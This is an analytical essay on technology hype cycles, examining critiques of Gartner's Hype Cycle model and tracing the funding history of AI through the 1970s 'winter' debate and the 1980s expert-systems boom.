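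Jeffrey Funk's *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, described who gains from high expectations. Consultants sell advice by persuading companies that their strategies are obsolete, and the number of such consultants had risen fivefold since 1970. American universities had about 16 entrepreneurship programmes in 1970 and more than 2,000 in 2014. University press offices often imply that commercial use is close when the researchers know it is years away, and online journalists need page views.

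Funk's account supports the critics because it shows people making choices that the chart leaves out. It also supports Fenn, because if thousands of consultants, press officers and journalists each have their own reason to exaggerate, hype will recur without anyone planning it and will look much like a natural pattern. Some hype is deliberate, as the car makers' announcements about hydrogen suggest, but its regularity is better evidence of shared incentives than of a deliberate plan. Governments and employers can change those incentives, so people could alter the pattern even if nobody planned it.

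### Gartner's defence

Gartner has never held that all technologies move at the same speed or reach the same height. Linden and Fenn explained the differences in speed largely by circumstances outside the technology. A technology moves quickly if it is simple to use, runs on existing infrastructure and has several strong suppliers. It moves slowly if it needs new infrastructure, scarce skills, new regulation or a different way of doing business. They classed fuel cells as slow because they required a distribution network. People build networks and write regulations, so they have some control over the timing even in Gartner's model.

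The same report lists several ways a technology can leave the curve besides becoming a "ghost" or a "phoenix". It can go extinct when a competitor replaces it, as digital high-definition television replaced the analogue version. Other products can absorb it, or it can split into several technologies, each with its own prospects.

Gartner's current explanations are also cautious about recovery. On the page that introduces the charts, Gartner asks when a technology's claims will pay off, "if at all". In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a speaker says that a technology "might actually reach" the plateau, and calls the trough the place where people find out whether it works. Gartner's method, as CIO Wiki reproduces it, continues the line past the plateau into a "Swamp of Diminishing Returns" and a "Cliff of Obsolescence", where old systems become a burden. deepfreeze9, by contrast, compares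 the plateau to an idyllic life that goes on for ever.

Gartner doesn't claim in the text of these documents that recovery is assured, but its drawing shows a single line with no branch for technologies that never recover. Fenn was proud that people understood the shape without any explanation, but this means that many of them never read the text, which contains all the warnings.

If the exceptions allow a technology to skip the peak, stay in the trough for twenty years, swing back and forth, shrink, merge or vanish, then hardly any history would count against the model, and it predicts very little. Without those exceptions, the curve predicts a particular path that many technologies don't follow. Linden and Fenn's word "most" makes the curve a claim about frequency, which can be tested by counting, but the available counts don't support "most" for the whole curve.

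Gartner treats the cycle as avoidable for a single company but inevitable for the market. According to the method text on CIO Wiki, technology planners should "flatten" the peak and the trough inside their own organisations by encouraging more realistic expectations. Fenn told Your Majesty much the same: "If you know it's coming, you can dampen its effect." Yet the method text also refers to opportunities that arise from "the inevitability of the Hype Cycle", and recommends getting ahead of the crowd. These positions are consistent if only a few companies follow the advice. If most did, the market's peak and trough would flatten too, so the cycle would not be inevitable.

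### Forecasts that change the outcome

The American sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 article of that name. His example was a solvent bank that fails because its customers hear a false rumour that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. deepfreeze9 suspects that the Gartner curve can deepen a trough in the same way, by scaring off investors. Journalists who know the curve may also look for a story of disillusionment when they think one is due.

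A forecast that people believe can also prevent what it predicts. A ministry that expects private investors to abandon a field may support it until they return. If the slump never comes, the forecast will look wrong even though it helped prevent the slump.

Both effects might seem to make any public forecast of a crash worthless. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that this is not so. A forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction in advance. Suppose that funding for a field would fall by 20 percent next year if nobody published a forecast. Let F be the decline that a consultancy forecasts and b the extra cut, in percentage points, that funders make for each point of F. The actual decline is

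D = 20 + bF.

The forecast comes true when D equals F, which gives F = 20 / (1 − b) as long as b is less than 1. A negative b means that funders or governments counteract the forecast.

| Reaction to the forecast | b | Actual decline after a forecast of 20 percent | Forecast that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | 0 | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Funders follow it | 0.5 | 30 percent | 40 percent |
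| A government leans against it | −0.5 | 10 percent | 13 percent |
| Funders panic | 1.2 | 44 percent | 100 percent |

In the second row, a consultancy that forecasts a 40 percent fall will be exactly right, although its forecast caused half of the fall. In the last row, funders react so strongly that only a forecast of a total loss of funding would be accurate. The accuracy of the forecast does not show in either case that the decline would have happened without it.

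Sometimes no public forecast can be right. Suppose a ministry rescues the field whenever the published forecast is a funding decline of 15 percent or more, and that funding falls by 5 percent with the rescue and by 20 percent without it. Any forecast of 15 percent or more triggers the rescue, so the real decline is 5 percent. Any lower forecast doesn't trigger it, so the real decline is 20 percent. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani avoided this problem by assuming that people's reactions change gradually with the forecast, whereas this ministry's reaction changes abruptly at 15 percent.

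"Deterministic" can mean that the cycle is predictable or that it happens regardless of what people believe about it. A forecaster may predict a decline by correctly judging what funders will choose, even though every funder is free to choose differently. Prediction therefore remains possible when forecasts influence the outcome, but that influence shows that the cycle depends partly on people's beliefs.

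The evidence that Gartner's chart itself moves markets is weak and comes mainly from reports of clients who budget by it. A better-documented example of people trying to prevent a forecast from coming true comes from nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre.

In 2003 Vicki Colvin, an American chemist, warned Congress that genetically modified crops had gone from "wow" to "yuck" in the public mind, and that nanotechnology could go the same way. That year Congress passed a law making the study of nanotechnology's ethical and environmental effects part of the national research programme. Arie Rip's *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006) treats the story about crops as a folk theory, one that practitioners use to guide their own future actions. He noted that it was conditional, since the scientists thought the pattern would recur unless they changed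 their ways.

Rip also thought the history was wrong, because public reaction to genetic engineering had not begun with an innocent "wow" that later turned to "yuck". centernanosociety's *nanophobia phobia* (2006), a blog post on his argument, quotes his observation that critical debate was "present from the beginning" and traces public unease back to the 1970s. Soft Machines' *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists* adds that Rip doubted the story's assumption that the public is fickle.

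Nanotechnology never faced the kind of public rejection that genetically modified food faced in Europe. The precautions may have prevented it, or the scientists may have feared something that was never going to happen. No comparison can show which is true, because nanotechnology developed only once and everybody in the field had heard the warning. The same problem affects any attempt to show that the Gartner curve caused or prevented a slump.

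Nanotechnology avoided a public backlash but still disappointed commercially. Funk recalls that in 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast that the field would be worth a trillion dollars by 2015. He put the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, the two most hyped materials, at far less than five billion dollars. The comparison is a little unfair because the forecast covered the whole field. Even so, the disappointment seems to have been commercial, not the public backlash that the scientists had guarded against.

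### Theories with conditions

A less deterministic theory would explain what a boom, a crash or a recovery depends on. Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions for a speculative bubble do this, though more for the boom than the recovery. Bareis and colleagues mention two other alternatives. One is the "hype helix" proposed by Roberson and colleagues, who studied national strategies for quantum technology. In this model, scientists, politicians and industry keep reshaping the promises between them. A helix has no final stage, so it doesn't imply that a technology will eventually succeed. The other is to build several scenarios and work out what a ministry would do in each. Scenarios are useful for planning, but they can't be wrong in the way a forecast can.

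Funk proposes examining the economics of each technology instead, by asking what existing customers report, whether suppliers make money, whether costs are falling, and how they compare with those of the older technology. For example, he pointed out that ride-sharing services use the same cars, drivers and roads as taxis. These questions are better than asking where a technology sits on the hype cycle, but the answers can still mislead. In the same article, Funk doubted the prospects of electric cars because Tesla had lost money for years and its cars cost about three times as much as the cheapest conventional ones. He also noted that battery costs were falling rapidly, which turned out to matter more.

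Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan-British economist, set out the most ambitious theory of booms, crashes and recoveries in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). Like Fenn, she drew on Kondratiev and Schumpeter, but she studied whole clusters of technologies instead of single ones. She counted five technological revolutions since the 1770s: mechanised cotton mills; steam and railways; steel and electricity; oil, cars and mass production; and, from 1971, computers and telecommunications. Each revolution starts what she calls a great surge of development, which takes about half a century to spread through the economy.

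A surge has two halves. In the first, which Perez calls installation, investors pour money into the new industries and their infrastructure until share prices rise far above what the companies' earnings justify, and a crash follows. In the second, deployment, the new technologies spread through the rest of the economy. Industry uses infrastructure that the bubble paid for, as British manufacturers used railway lines on which the shareholders of the 1840s had lost fortunes. In the Gartner curve, recovery comes mainly from better products. Perez adds another cause, the infrastructure that remains after the crash and that later users can get cheaply.

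A turning point separates the two halves, when governments and other institutions have to change the rules, for example by regulating finance and making sure that enough people can afford the new products. Perez does not think this happens by itself or on schedule. By her dating, one turning point lasted about two years in the late 1840s, while another ran in the United States from the crash of 1929 until 1943. She also denies that the technology determines which rules emerge. The democratic United States, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union all used mass production but organised it very differently.

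Perez therefore largely avoids the charges that technology alone drives events and that choices make no difference, but the order of events in her account is fixed, since every surge goes through the same phases in the same sequence. Her theory also can't show whether recovery is assured, because she selected revolutions that transformed the economy. All four that had run their course by 2002 had a deployment period, but a cluster of technologies that boomed, crashed and left little behind would not be on her list.

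Perez's dates are movable too. In 2002 she placed the latest turning point after the dotcom crash. After the 2008 financial crisis, *The double bubble at the turn of the century* (2009) argued that the two crashes belonged to a single process. That may be right, but a turning point that can last two years or more than a decade is about as hard to refute as a hype cycle in which a technology can stay in the trough. A company also can't use her theory to decide whether to buy a particular product, because the theory describes whole economies, and a surge can succeed while many of its technologies fail.

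### What is left of the four claims

The early stages of the curve tend to follow the model's order, but the later stages show no such regularity. Publicity often comes before usefulness, for the reasons Funk gives, and expectations that exceed what a product can do usually have to fall. But fast technologies skip the peak, and criticism of genetic engineering began at the same time as the enthusiasm.

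Technologies do not always recover after the hype fades. Gartner's own documents contradict the idea that they do, and people who rely on it have usually taken it from the drawing of the curve. Supporters of a technology who cite the curve during a slump need the same evidence as anyone else, such as falling costs or returning customers.

Technology alone does not drive the sequence either, although physical limits do matter. A fuel cell cannot last longer than its materials allow, however much people believe in it. But belief and money affect how soon engineers find better materials and whether they still have funding when they do.

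Participants' choices can change the cycle, except perhaps when the participants are small. A small company can stay calm during a boom but can't stop it. A government, a dominant firm, or a group of funders who commit before enthusiasm fades can often do much more. The German states that kept financing fuel cells after newspapers lost interest did not make the technology succeed, but they kept the research going through the disappointment.

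## Did AI go through a winter in the 1970s?

In the standard chronology, the first AI winter lasted from about 1974 to 1980 and was caused by the broken promises of the 1960s. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh thinks this winter never happened. Both views may be right, because Haigh looks mainly at the number of people in the field, while the standard account is about money.

### The usual story

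Early promises about AI were extravagant. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Haigh's 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, quotes a 1960 prediction by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations. Simon expected computers to duplicate the brain's ability to solve problems within a decade, and he foresaw a workforce with more wheelbarrow pushers and fewer scientists and executives. None of this had happened by 1970.

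One reason was that most AI programs worked by searching, trying sequences of steps until one led to the goal. A program with b choices at each step and a goal d steps away may have to examine b^d sequences. With ten choices per step, a goal five steps away means at most 100,000 sequences, but a goal fifteen steps away means up to a million billion. A computer a thousand times as fast gets only three steps further in the same time. Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion. They could limit it with rules of thumb for a particular problem, but those rules seldom helped with other problems. In the 1970s theorists also showed that many of the problems AI researchers had chosen belonged to a class for which no known method avoided the explosion.

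Funders lost patience with machine translation first. In 1964 the American government set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) on behalf of the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA. Its seven scientists, led by John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. They recommended research on tools to help human translators, and on how to avoid producing translations that nobody read. American agencies then stopped funding machine translation at about the same time, possibly because several had relied on the same committee.

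Neural networks lost favour a few years later. Frank Rosenblatt had developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in a university laboratory with US Navy funding. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and "fires" if the total exceeds a threshold. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proved that perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable weights could not do some simple tasks.

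The best-known example is a perceptron, with weights a and b and threshold t, that should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It must fire when only the first input is on, so a > t, and when only the second is on, so b > t. It must not fire when both are off, so t ≥ 0. But then a + b > 2t ≥ t, so the perceptron also fires when both inputs are on, whatever the weights. Networks with more layers can do the task, but nobody at the time had a good way to train them, and Minsky and Papert guessed that extra layers would not help much.

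Histories often blame the book for ending support for neural networks. According to the slides of a 2023 talk by Haigh, the leading textbooks in artificial intelligence had dropped all mention of connectionism by the early 1980s. This shows that the approach lost prestige, but not when it lost funding or how much it had received. Most American AI money was already going to laboratories whose leaders preferred symbolic AI, so neural networks had fairly little funding to lose. Minsky ran one of those laboratories, and he knew the rival approach well, having written his 1954 doctoral dissertation on neural networks. Researchers continued to work on such networks under other names, such as pattern recognition.

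The critic in Britain was James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who specialised in fluid mechanics. The Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of British university science, asked him to review AI. His report, submitted in 1972, divided the field into three parts: advanced automation, such as programs for industrial machinery; the use of computers to study the brain and behaviour; and work meant to connect the two, above all the building of robots with general abilities. Lighthill approved of much of the automation and brain research but thought the connecting work had failed.

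Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion, which he said rapidly cancelled out the advantages of more powerful computers. He highly praised SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for conversing in English about simulated toy blocks, but added, "One swallow does not make a summer." In 1973 the SRC published the *Lighthill Report* with comments by four other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The usual account is that the government then ended support for AI at most British universities.

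In the United States, most AI money came from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972). Its speech-understanding programme is the clearest case of a cut in the 1970s. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing, describes how Lawrence Roberts, the head of ARPA's computing office, started the programme in 1971 against the advice of a committee chaired by Pierce. Pierce had also chaired ALPAC and, by Roberts's account, thought it impossible to make a computer understand speech.

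Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers proposed 1,000 words, a quiet room, a few speakers and a restricted subject. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to pay for five more. After five years HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But DARPA and the researchers had not agreed in detail beforehand how to test the systems, and some of DARPA's managers thought the programme had failed. DARPA ended it without funding the second five years.

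J.C.R. Licklider, who had led ARPA's computing office before Roberts, later said that the project met its main objectives but had no conspicuously good device to show, and that many people felt speech understanding was ahead of its time. Performance had improved a lot, possibly beyond the written target, but DARPA still ended the funding. The managers seem to have compared the systems with what they had hoped for, which fits the hype-disappointment pattern. DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984, although IBM and others kept working on it.

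According to *Technology's Stories*, an online history magazine, ARPA "sobered up and began to cut AI funding" when the machines that researchers had promised did not appear.

### Haigh's evidence

Haigh looked for signs that the field shrank and found none. His main source is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest American society for computer scientists. SIGART's newsletter was an important place for AI researchers to share news and research summaries. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, when the SRC published Lighthill's report, and 3,500 by mid-1978.

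That is growth of about 23 percent a year (1,241 × 1.23^5 ≈ 3,500). Membership had doubled between 1969 and 1973, before the supposed winter, or about 19 percent a year. Computing in general grew much more slowly. ACM's total membership rose by less than half between 1969 and 1978, or under 5 percent a year, and by 1978 one member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

Haigh also counted how often English-language books mentioned "artificial intelligence". The phrase became steadily more common between 1970 and 1980, whereas its growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories call a golden age. He adds that the field gained institutions. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded their own association in 1979.

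The word count is the weaker evidence. Authors sometimes write about a technology to attack it, and Haigh himself mentions a series of books from this period that challenged the feasibility of AI. Books also take years to write, so a rise in the late 1970s may partly reflect excitement from a few years earlier.

The membership figures are much better evidence, but of research activity and interest rather than funding, since people could join SIGART without a grant. In the early 1980s its newsletter divided American AI into a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and a "diffuse set" of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. If much of the growth came from this last group, membership could have tripled without any new money for AI research. The figures also provide very little evidence about Britain, since the ACM is an American society.

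More members can even make money feel scarcer. Suppose the total budget for American AI research had stayed the same in dollars from 1973 to 1978. Consumer prices meanwhile rose by almost half, so the budget would have lost about a third of its buying power. With nearly three times as many people sharing it, each person's share would have bought about a quarter of what it had before. A researcher applying for a grant in 1978 might well have felt that AI was in a winter, even though the field was growing faster than ever.

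Even so, if an AI winter requires falling interest as well as falling funding, the United States did not have one between 1973 and 1978, because interest nearly tripled by the best available measure.

### Whose winter do people remember?

If the field was growing, the way ARPA funded it may explain why so many people remember a bad decade. Haigh points out that the agency awarded its large contracts without formal competition, and only to a few institutions. Those institutions felt any change at the agency most strongly. Their researchers and graduates were also the people most likely to give keynote lectures and write memoirs, so their experience became the accepted history of the field.

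AI research was concentrated among a few people and institutions. Of the nine invited papers at the 1977 international conference, Simon and his former students gave three, a student of one of those students gave another, and Minsky and John McCarthy, also founders of AI, gave one each. By Haigh's count, the seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977 had eight authors, all with degrees from MIT or Stanford. The National Research Council describes an upper tier of laboratories at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), and a lower tier at nine universities, including Maryland, Rutgers and Texas.

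Few people have asked AI researchers who never had informal ARPA contracts how they saw the 1970s. For example, a Rutgers professor who started an AI course in 1975 with two colleagues and a small grant would have had no such contract to lose, and the decade would have looked to her like a beginning.

The top laboratories had also become used to unusual freedom. In the 1960s ARPA asked for no specific deliverables, and researchers such as Newell, Minsky and McCarthy could work with little regard for immediate applications. They could therefore see hostility in a demand for progress reports that a chemist would have found normal. The National Research Council found that they did begin to feel boxed in by ARPA and that, to some extent, they were right.

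AI was also more exposed to a change of mood than most of computing. It needed large, expensive computers and had few products to attract commercial sponsors, so its leaders had to keep persuading a handful of officials that success was close. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, remembered that by the early 1970s "things had gotten a little bit weird", and he blamed the habit of making promises. Researchers who remember a winter are therefore accurately describing the part of the field where expectations and funding had been highest.

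### Did Congress cause the cuts?

Some of the pressure on ARPA was unrelated to AI's results. During the Vietnam War, many Americans came to think the military had too much influence over universities. Congress responded with a rule, usually called the Mansfield Amendment after Senator Mike Mansfield, that tied defence research to military needs.

Haigh's column dates the rule to 1973, which would put it right at the start of the supposed winter, but the National Research Council gives 1969, which is correct. The rule is section 203 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which became law on 19 November 1969. It barred the use of money authorised by that act for research without a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function, so the restriction covered one year's money.

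Section 203 did not last in that form. The House of Representatives had voted by May 1970 to drop it for the following year, according to Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970). Congress compromised in October. Section 204 of the next defence act, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-441* (1970), required only a "potential relationship" to a military function and left that judgement to the Secretary of Defense. Congress also said that the NSF should provide a larger share of government support for basic research. The strict test therefore ended more than three years before 1974.

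The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government spending for Congress, studied the effects of the strict test. Its *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* reports that the army, navy and air force reviewed about 6,600 research projects and disqualified 434. The disqualified projects that drew on that year's funds accounted for $8.8 million, about 2 percent of the money available for research. The navy gave up a study of tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough for it to matter. The air force decided to stop supporting 26 projects in nuclear physics.

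ARPA reviewed its own projects and disqualified none. The auditors thought ARPA had interpreted the law more broadly than the other services had. In particular, they questioned a project of nearly $9.6 million to develop computer methods for behavioural science, and thought the project might suit the NSF better.

These figures make it very unlikely that the amendment directly cut ARPA's spending on AI. Nuclear physics, a field with no comparable record of broken promises, lost far more. But the law may still have changed behaviour. Physics Today reported that the Defense Department was going further than the law required by applying the test to money from earlier years. The National Research Council says that Roberts and his successors had to justify AI by its immediate use to the military, and it considers the amendment the most important outside influence on that change.

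Roberts had also begun tightening control for his own reasons. After taking over the office in 1969, he made AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which he had to defend to the Defense Department and Congress. Disappointment with AI mattered too, but the office was already asking harder questions of everyone it funded. A laboratory with a good military application could do well under the new rules even if AI as a whole had disappointed.

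### Why did the SRC ask Lighthill?

The SRC gave an early steer to Lighthill's report on AI, which only appeared to be independent, according to Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020). Agar, a historian of science, went through the papers of Lighthill and of Donald Michie, the leading AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh. His account differs from the usual one, in which Lighthill was an impartial outsider who found AI inadequate. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions that the SRC was worried about costs.

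Haigh goes further than Agar and says that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory, then the most important in Britain. The SRC could have hinted at what it expected without having already decided to withdraw the money.

Some people at Edinburgh would certainly have welcomed a decision against Michie. Agar cites the sociologist James Fleck, who wrote that AI's concentration of talent, its publicity and its light teaching load had attracted hostility from departments with heavy teaching duties. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that difficulties within Edinburgh's AI group had driven away two of its leading scientists, Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins.

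Agar argues that throughout his career Lighthill believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He once delayed a paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for designers of aircraft engines. General-purpose robots served neither industry nor biologists, so he would probably have disliked such work even if nobody had oversold it. Michie did have commercial links, including a company set up at the university to sell software for a programming language developed in his department, and Agar wonders whether Lighthill ignored them.

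AI researchers objected to the report at once. McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. He also wrote that if one takes Lighthill's three categories seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately" (quoted in Agar). Michie called Lighthill unqualified and hasty, and said he had not consulted enough experts, especially abroad. Lighthill spent 39 working days on the review. The complaint about consultation is not entirely fair, because the report lists about fifty people, including Minsky, McCarthy and Winograd.

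The three categories were less foreign to AI than McCarthy suggested. Agar found that Michie had drawn almost the same map of the field for the SRC in the 1960s, with automation at one end, research on the nervous system at the other, and a bridge between them that he marked with a question mark.

Failed promises were therefore part of Lighthill's argument, but money worries at the SRC, a quarrel at Edinburgh and his own strong preference for applications also worked against AI. Galanos (2023) takes a similar view of AI's history as a whole in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, an Edinburgh doctoral thesis. Galanos lists personal interests, academic rivalry and political games, along with researchers' exaggerated promises, among the forces that turned AI from a grand vision into a narrower applied field.

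### What happened to the money?

A funding winter should show up in budgets, but nobody seems to have published a good series of spending figures for the 1970s. The National Research Council's tables of federal AI spending begin in 1984, when the total was about 106 million dollars, so they cannot show whether spending fell ten years earlier.

For the 1970s the council instead offers a judgement that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". It does not say whether it allowed for inflation, which would have eroded a flat budget quickly. It relied mainly on published accounts and interviews with leaders of AI research centres, and made little use of the agencies' own records. Still, those leaders had complained about DARPA's new demands, so they would probably have remembered a large cut.

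Money did move away from robotics. In the council's account, questions raised by Lighthill's report led the Defense Department to set up a panel to assess DARPA's AI programme. The panel, which included leading AI researchers, raised some of the same doubts. DARPA then shifted funds to research with a definite mission, which hurt SRI, the home of the mobile robot Shakey. It is uncertain how much Lighthill's report contributed to this shift. The AI researcher Saul Amarel maintained that it "didn't affect this country".

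The speech programme complicates the story further, because ARPA made this large new commitment in the years when it had supposedly become more cautious. In the 1960s MIT's main ARPA-funded computing project had spent about a third of its annual 2.3 million dollars on AI, or some 770,000 dollars. The speech programme cost about four times that AI spending each year from 1971 to 1976, spread over several institutions. Its end was a real loss, but it brought spending down from a recent peak. Only DARPA's contract records would show whether spending also fell below its late-1960s level.

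British evidence is no better. Lighthill, defending his own work, claimed in 1982 that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to the sidelines. That year Roger Needham, who had broadly agreed with Lighthill's conclusions in 1973, co-wrote a review of British AI that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had no reason to embarrass Lighthill, so his recommendation suggests that the group had been short of staff and facilities.

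### Country by country, laboratory by laboratory

| Part of the field | Money | Research | Most likely cause of any loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| American machine translation | Collapsed after 1966 | Fell with the money | Poor results compared with human translators |
| American neural networks | Probably faded around 1970, but no figures | Continued under other names | Proven limits and a stronger rival |
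| MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon | Little change in dollars, with more conditions | Continued | Demands for military relevance |
| SRI | Robotics funds fell | Suffered in robotics | Doubts about robotics and demands for relevance |
| American speech understanding | Rose in 1971, stopped in 1976 | Continued at IBM and elsewhere | DARPA's managers thought it had failed |
| Other American universities | Unknown | Probably grew | None known |
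| Britain | Fell, by most accounts | Continued at Edinburgh on a smaller scale | Lighthill's report and the reasons behind it |

The case for an AI winter in the 1970s is strongest in Britain, where AI research had one main funder and one dominant laboratory, and a single report, by Lighthill, damaged the standing of both the field and its leader. Even there, the term "winter" applies mainly to the research on general-purpose robots that Lighthill condemned, and disappointment was only one of several causes.

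As far as the evidence goes, Haigh is right that the United States did not have a general AI winter in the 1970s, although the claim would have seemed strange to a roboticist at SRI in 1975 or a speech researcher at the end of 1976. American funders abandoned particular lines of work at different times over ten years, and machine translation lost its funding eight years before the winter is supposed to have begun. Meanwhile, the number of people interested in AI kept rising, and programs improved. In 1972, for example, Stanford researchers began work on MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections that became a model for the expert systems companies bought in the 1980s.

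## What caused the AI collapse of the late 1980s?

In August 1984, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main society for AI researchers in the United States, held its annual conference in Austin, Texas. By then the conference looked like a trade fair, and one session was about whether the boom would end badly. The session's transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), is usually cited as the source of the phrase "AI winter".

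Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist, introduced the session by saying that researchers with more than about four years in the field were uneasy because expectations might be too high. He then sketched a worst case for 1989. The Pentagon's new AI programme would collapse because its self-driving vehicles didn't work. Japan's rival programme would come to nothing, every start-up would fail, and the big companies would lose interest. Nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers would hurriedly rename their projects.

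McDermott said that "some" called this condition the AI Winter, so he did not claim to have invented the phrase. Scientists had recently warned that smoke from a nuclear war might block the sun and chill the planet, an effect they called nuclear winter. Somebody had asked McDermott whether "nuclear winter" meant the end of funding for nuclear weapons. He thought neither the worst case nor a milder version of it was likely.

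Later accounts often credit the warning to other people. An archived encyclopedia article, *AI winter*, names Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, and other versions pair Schank with John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon. In these versions, they described a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. Nobody on the panel described this chain. Minsky wasn't a panellist, and McDermott argued against the whole idea. Schank did speak, but he called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He may have given the better-known warning on another occasion.

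### What the panel disagreed about

Schank worried that many big companies had set up AI groups with people who had read only a book or two about the subject. He expected these groups to produce less than their managers hoped, the companies' presidents to then complain to officials at the top of the Defense Department, and research money to dry up. He admitted that he had overpromised too. Ten years earlier, when a colleague told him that his goals were too hard, he had replied that he could reach them in ten years. "I haven't done them," he told the audience.

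John McDermott doubted that disappointed people withdraw their support. He considered what would happen if customers misjudged which tasks AI programs could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed, or how well the finished programs would perform. In each case, he thought customers would learn better and carry on, as long as a reasonable share of the programs were helpful. An audience member objected that the companies with the least training did have high expectations and controlled a lot of the money.

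Ron Ohlander, who worked for DARPA, expected a shakeout among the companies selling AI software and machines but thought government funding would probably grow. When asked whether DARPA might abandon AI projects again, as it had with speech understanding in the 1970s, he put the chances at "nil". He cited the enthusiasm of the agency's director, Robert Cooper, who left the following year.

### How expert systems worked

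An expert system had two separate parts. The knowledge base held the rules, and the inference engine worked out which of them applied to the case at hand. A program for assembling computer orders might hold these rules:

- If the order includes a disk drive and the main cabinet is full, add a second cabinet.
- If there is a second cabinet, add a power supply for it.
- If there is a second cabinet, add a cable that reaches the first one.

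For an order with a disk drive and a full cabinet, the engine applies the rule that adds a second cabinet. That makes the conditions of the other two rules true, so the engine also applies them, and it stops when no rule can add anything new. This method is called forward chaining. MYCIN, the program for diagnosing blood infections, used backward chaining, which starts from a possible conclusion and looks for rules and facts that would support it.

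Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed an expert, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the rules that had led to it and asked the expert what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor whose group built MYCIN, believed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. His group removed MYCIN's medical rules and kept the engine, which they called Emycin. Companies later sold similar empty engines, known as shells, for customers to fill with their own rules.

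The standard example of success was XCON, also called R1, which John McDermott designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers could choose among many parts for their VAX computers, and somebody had to check that each order was complete and that the parts would fit together. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, DEC had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for this. Teaching notes from the University of Auckland reproduce a rule for deciding whether a disk can go into a particular cabinet, and describe the "mind-numbing triviality" of such decisions. Mistakes could still be expensive, and the notes mention other makers' installations that were delayed for weeks because nobody had ordered a cable.

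Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the first release of XCON had 480 rules and that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year with XCON and a related system. Middlesex puts the savings from XCON alone at $25 million a year, and reports that the system had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. Some histories give $40 million as the total over six years. All these figures seem to come from DEC, which had reason to overstate them, but even the lowest savings estimate would have covered a lot of programming costs.

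Few other systems had comparable evidence behind them. A member of the 1984 audience said he couldn't see any successful expert systems in use besides XCON. John McDermott named several, but said he didn't know how much money they saved or how regularly companies used those outside DEC.

### Lisp machines and public money

Start-ups sold expert-system shells, consulting and ready-made systems, and according to one founder, a new company opened about every week. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts commercial investment at about $1 billion a year in 1985. IBM, General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use.

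Some of the money went to specialized computers. Most American AI researchers programmed in a language called Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary machines. Two MIT spinoffs, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, and Texas Instruments and Xerox sold their own versions. The machines also came with very good programming tools.

Other governments joined in because Japan's trade ministry had set aside about $850 million in 1981 for the Fifth Generation project, which was meant to produce computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Japanese companies had already overtaken American ones in televisions and motorcycles, and Feigenbaum presented the project as a serious threat to the American economy. He called for a national effort on the scale of the space shuttle. Britain launched the Alvey programme, and the European Community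 launched ESPRIT. American companies formed a research consortium, which backed Doug Lenat's Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense as rules and facts. Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 2,000 person-years of work before it could learn the rest by reading.

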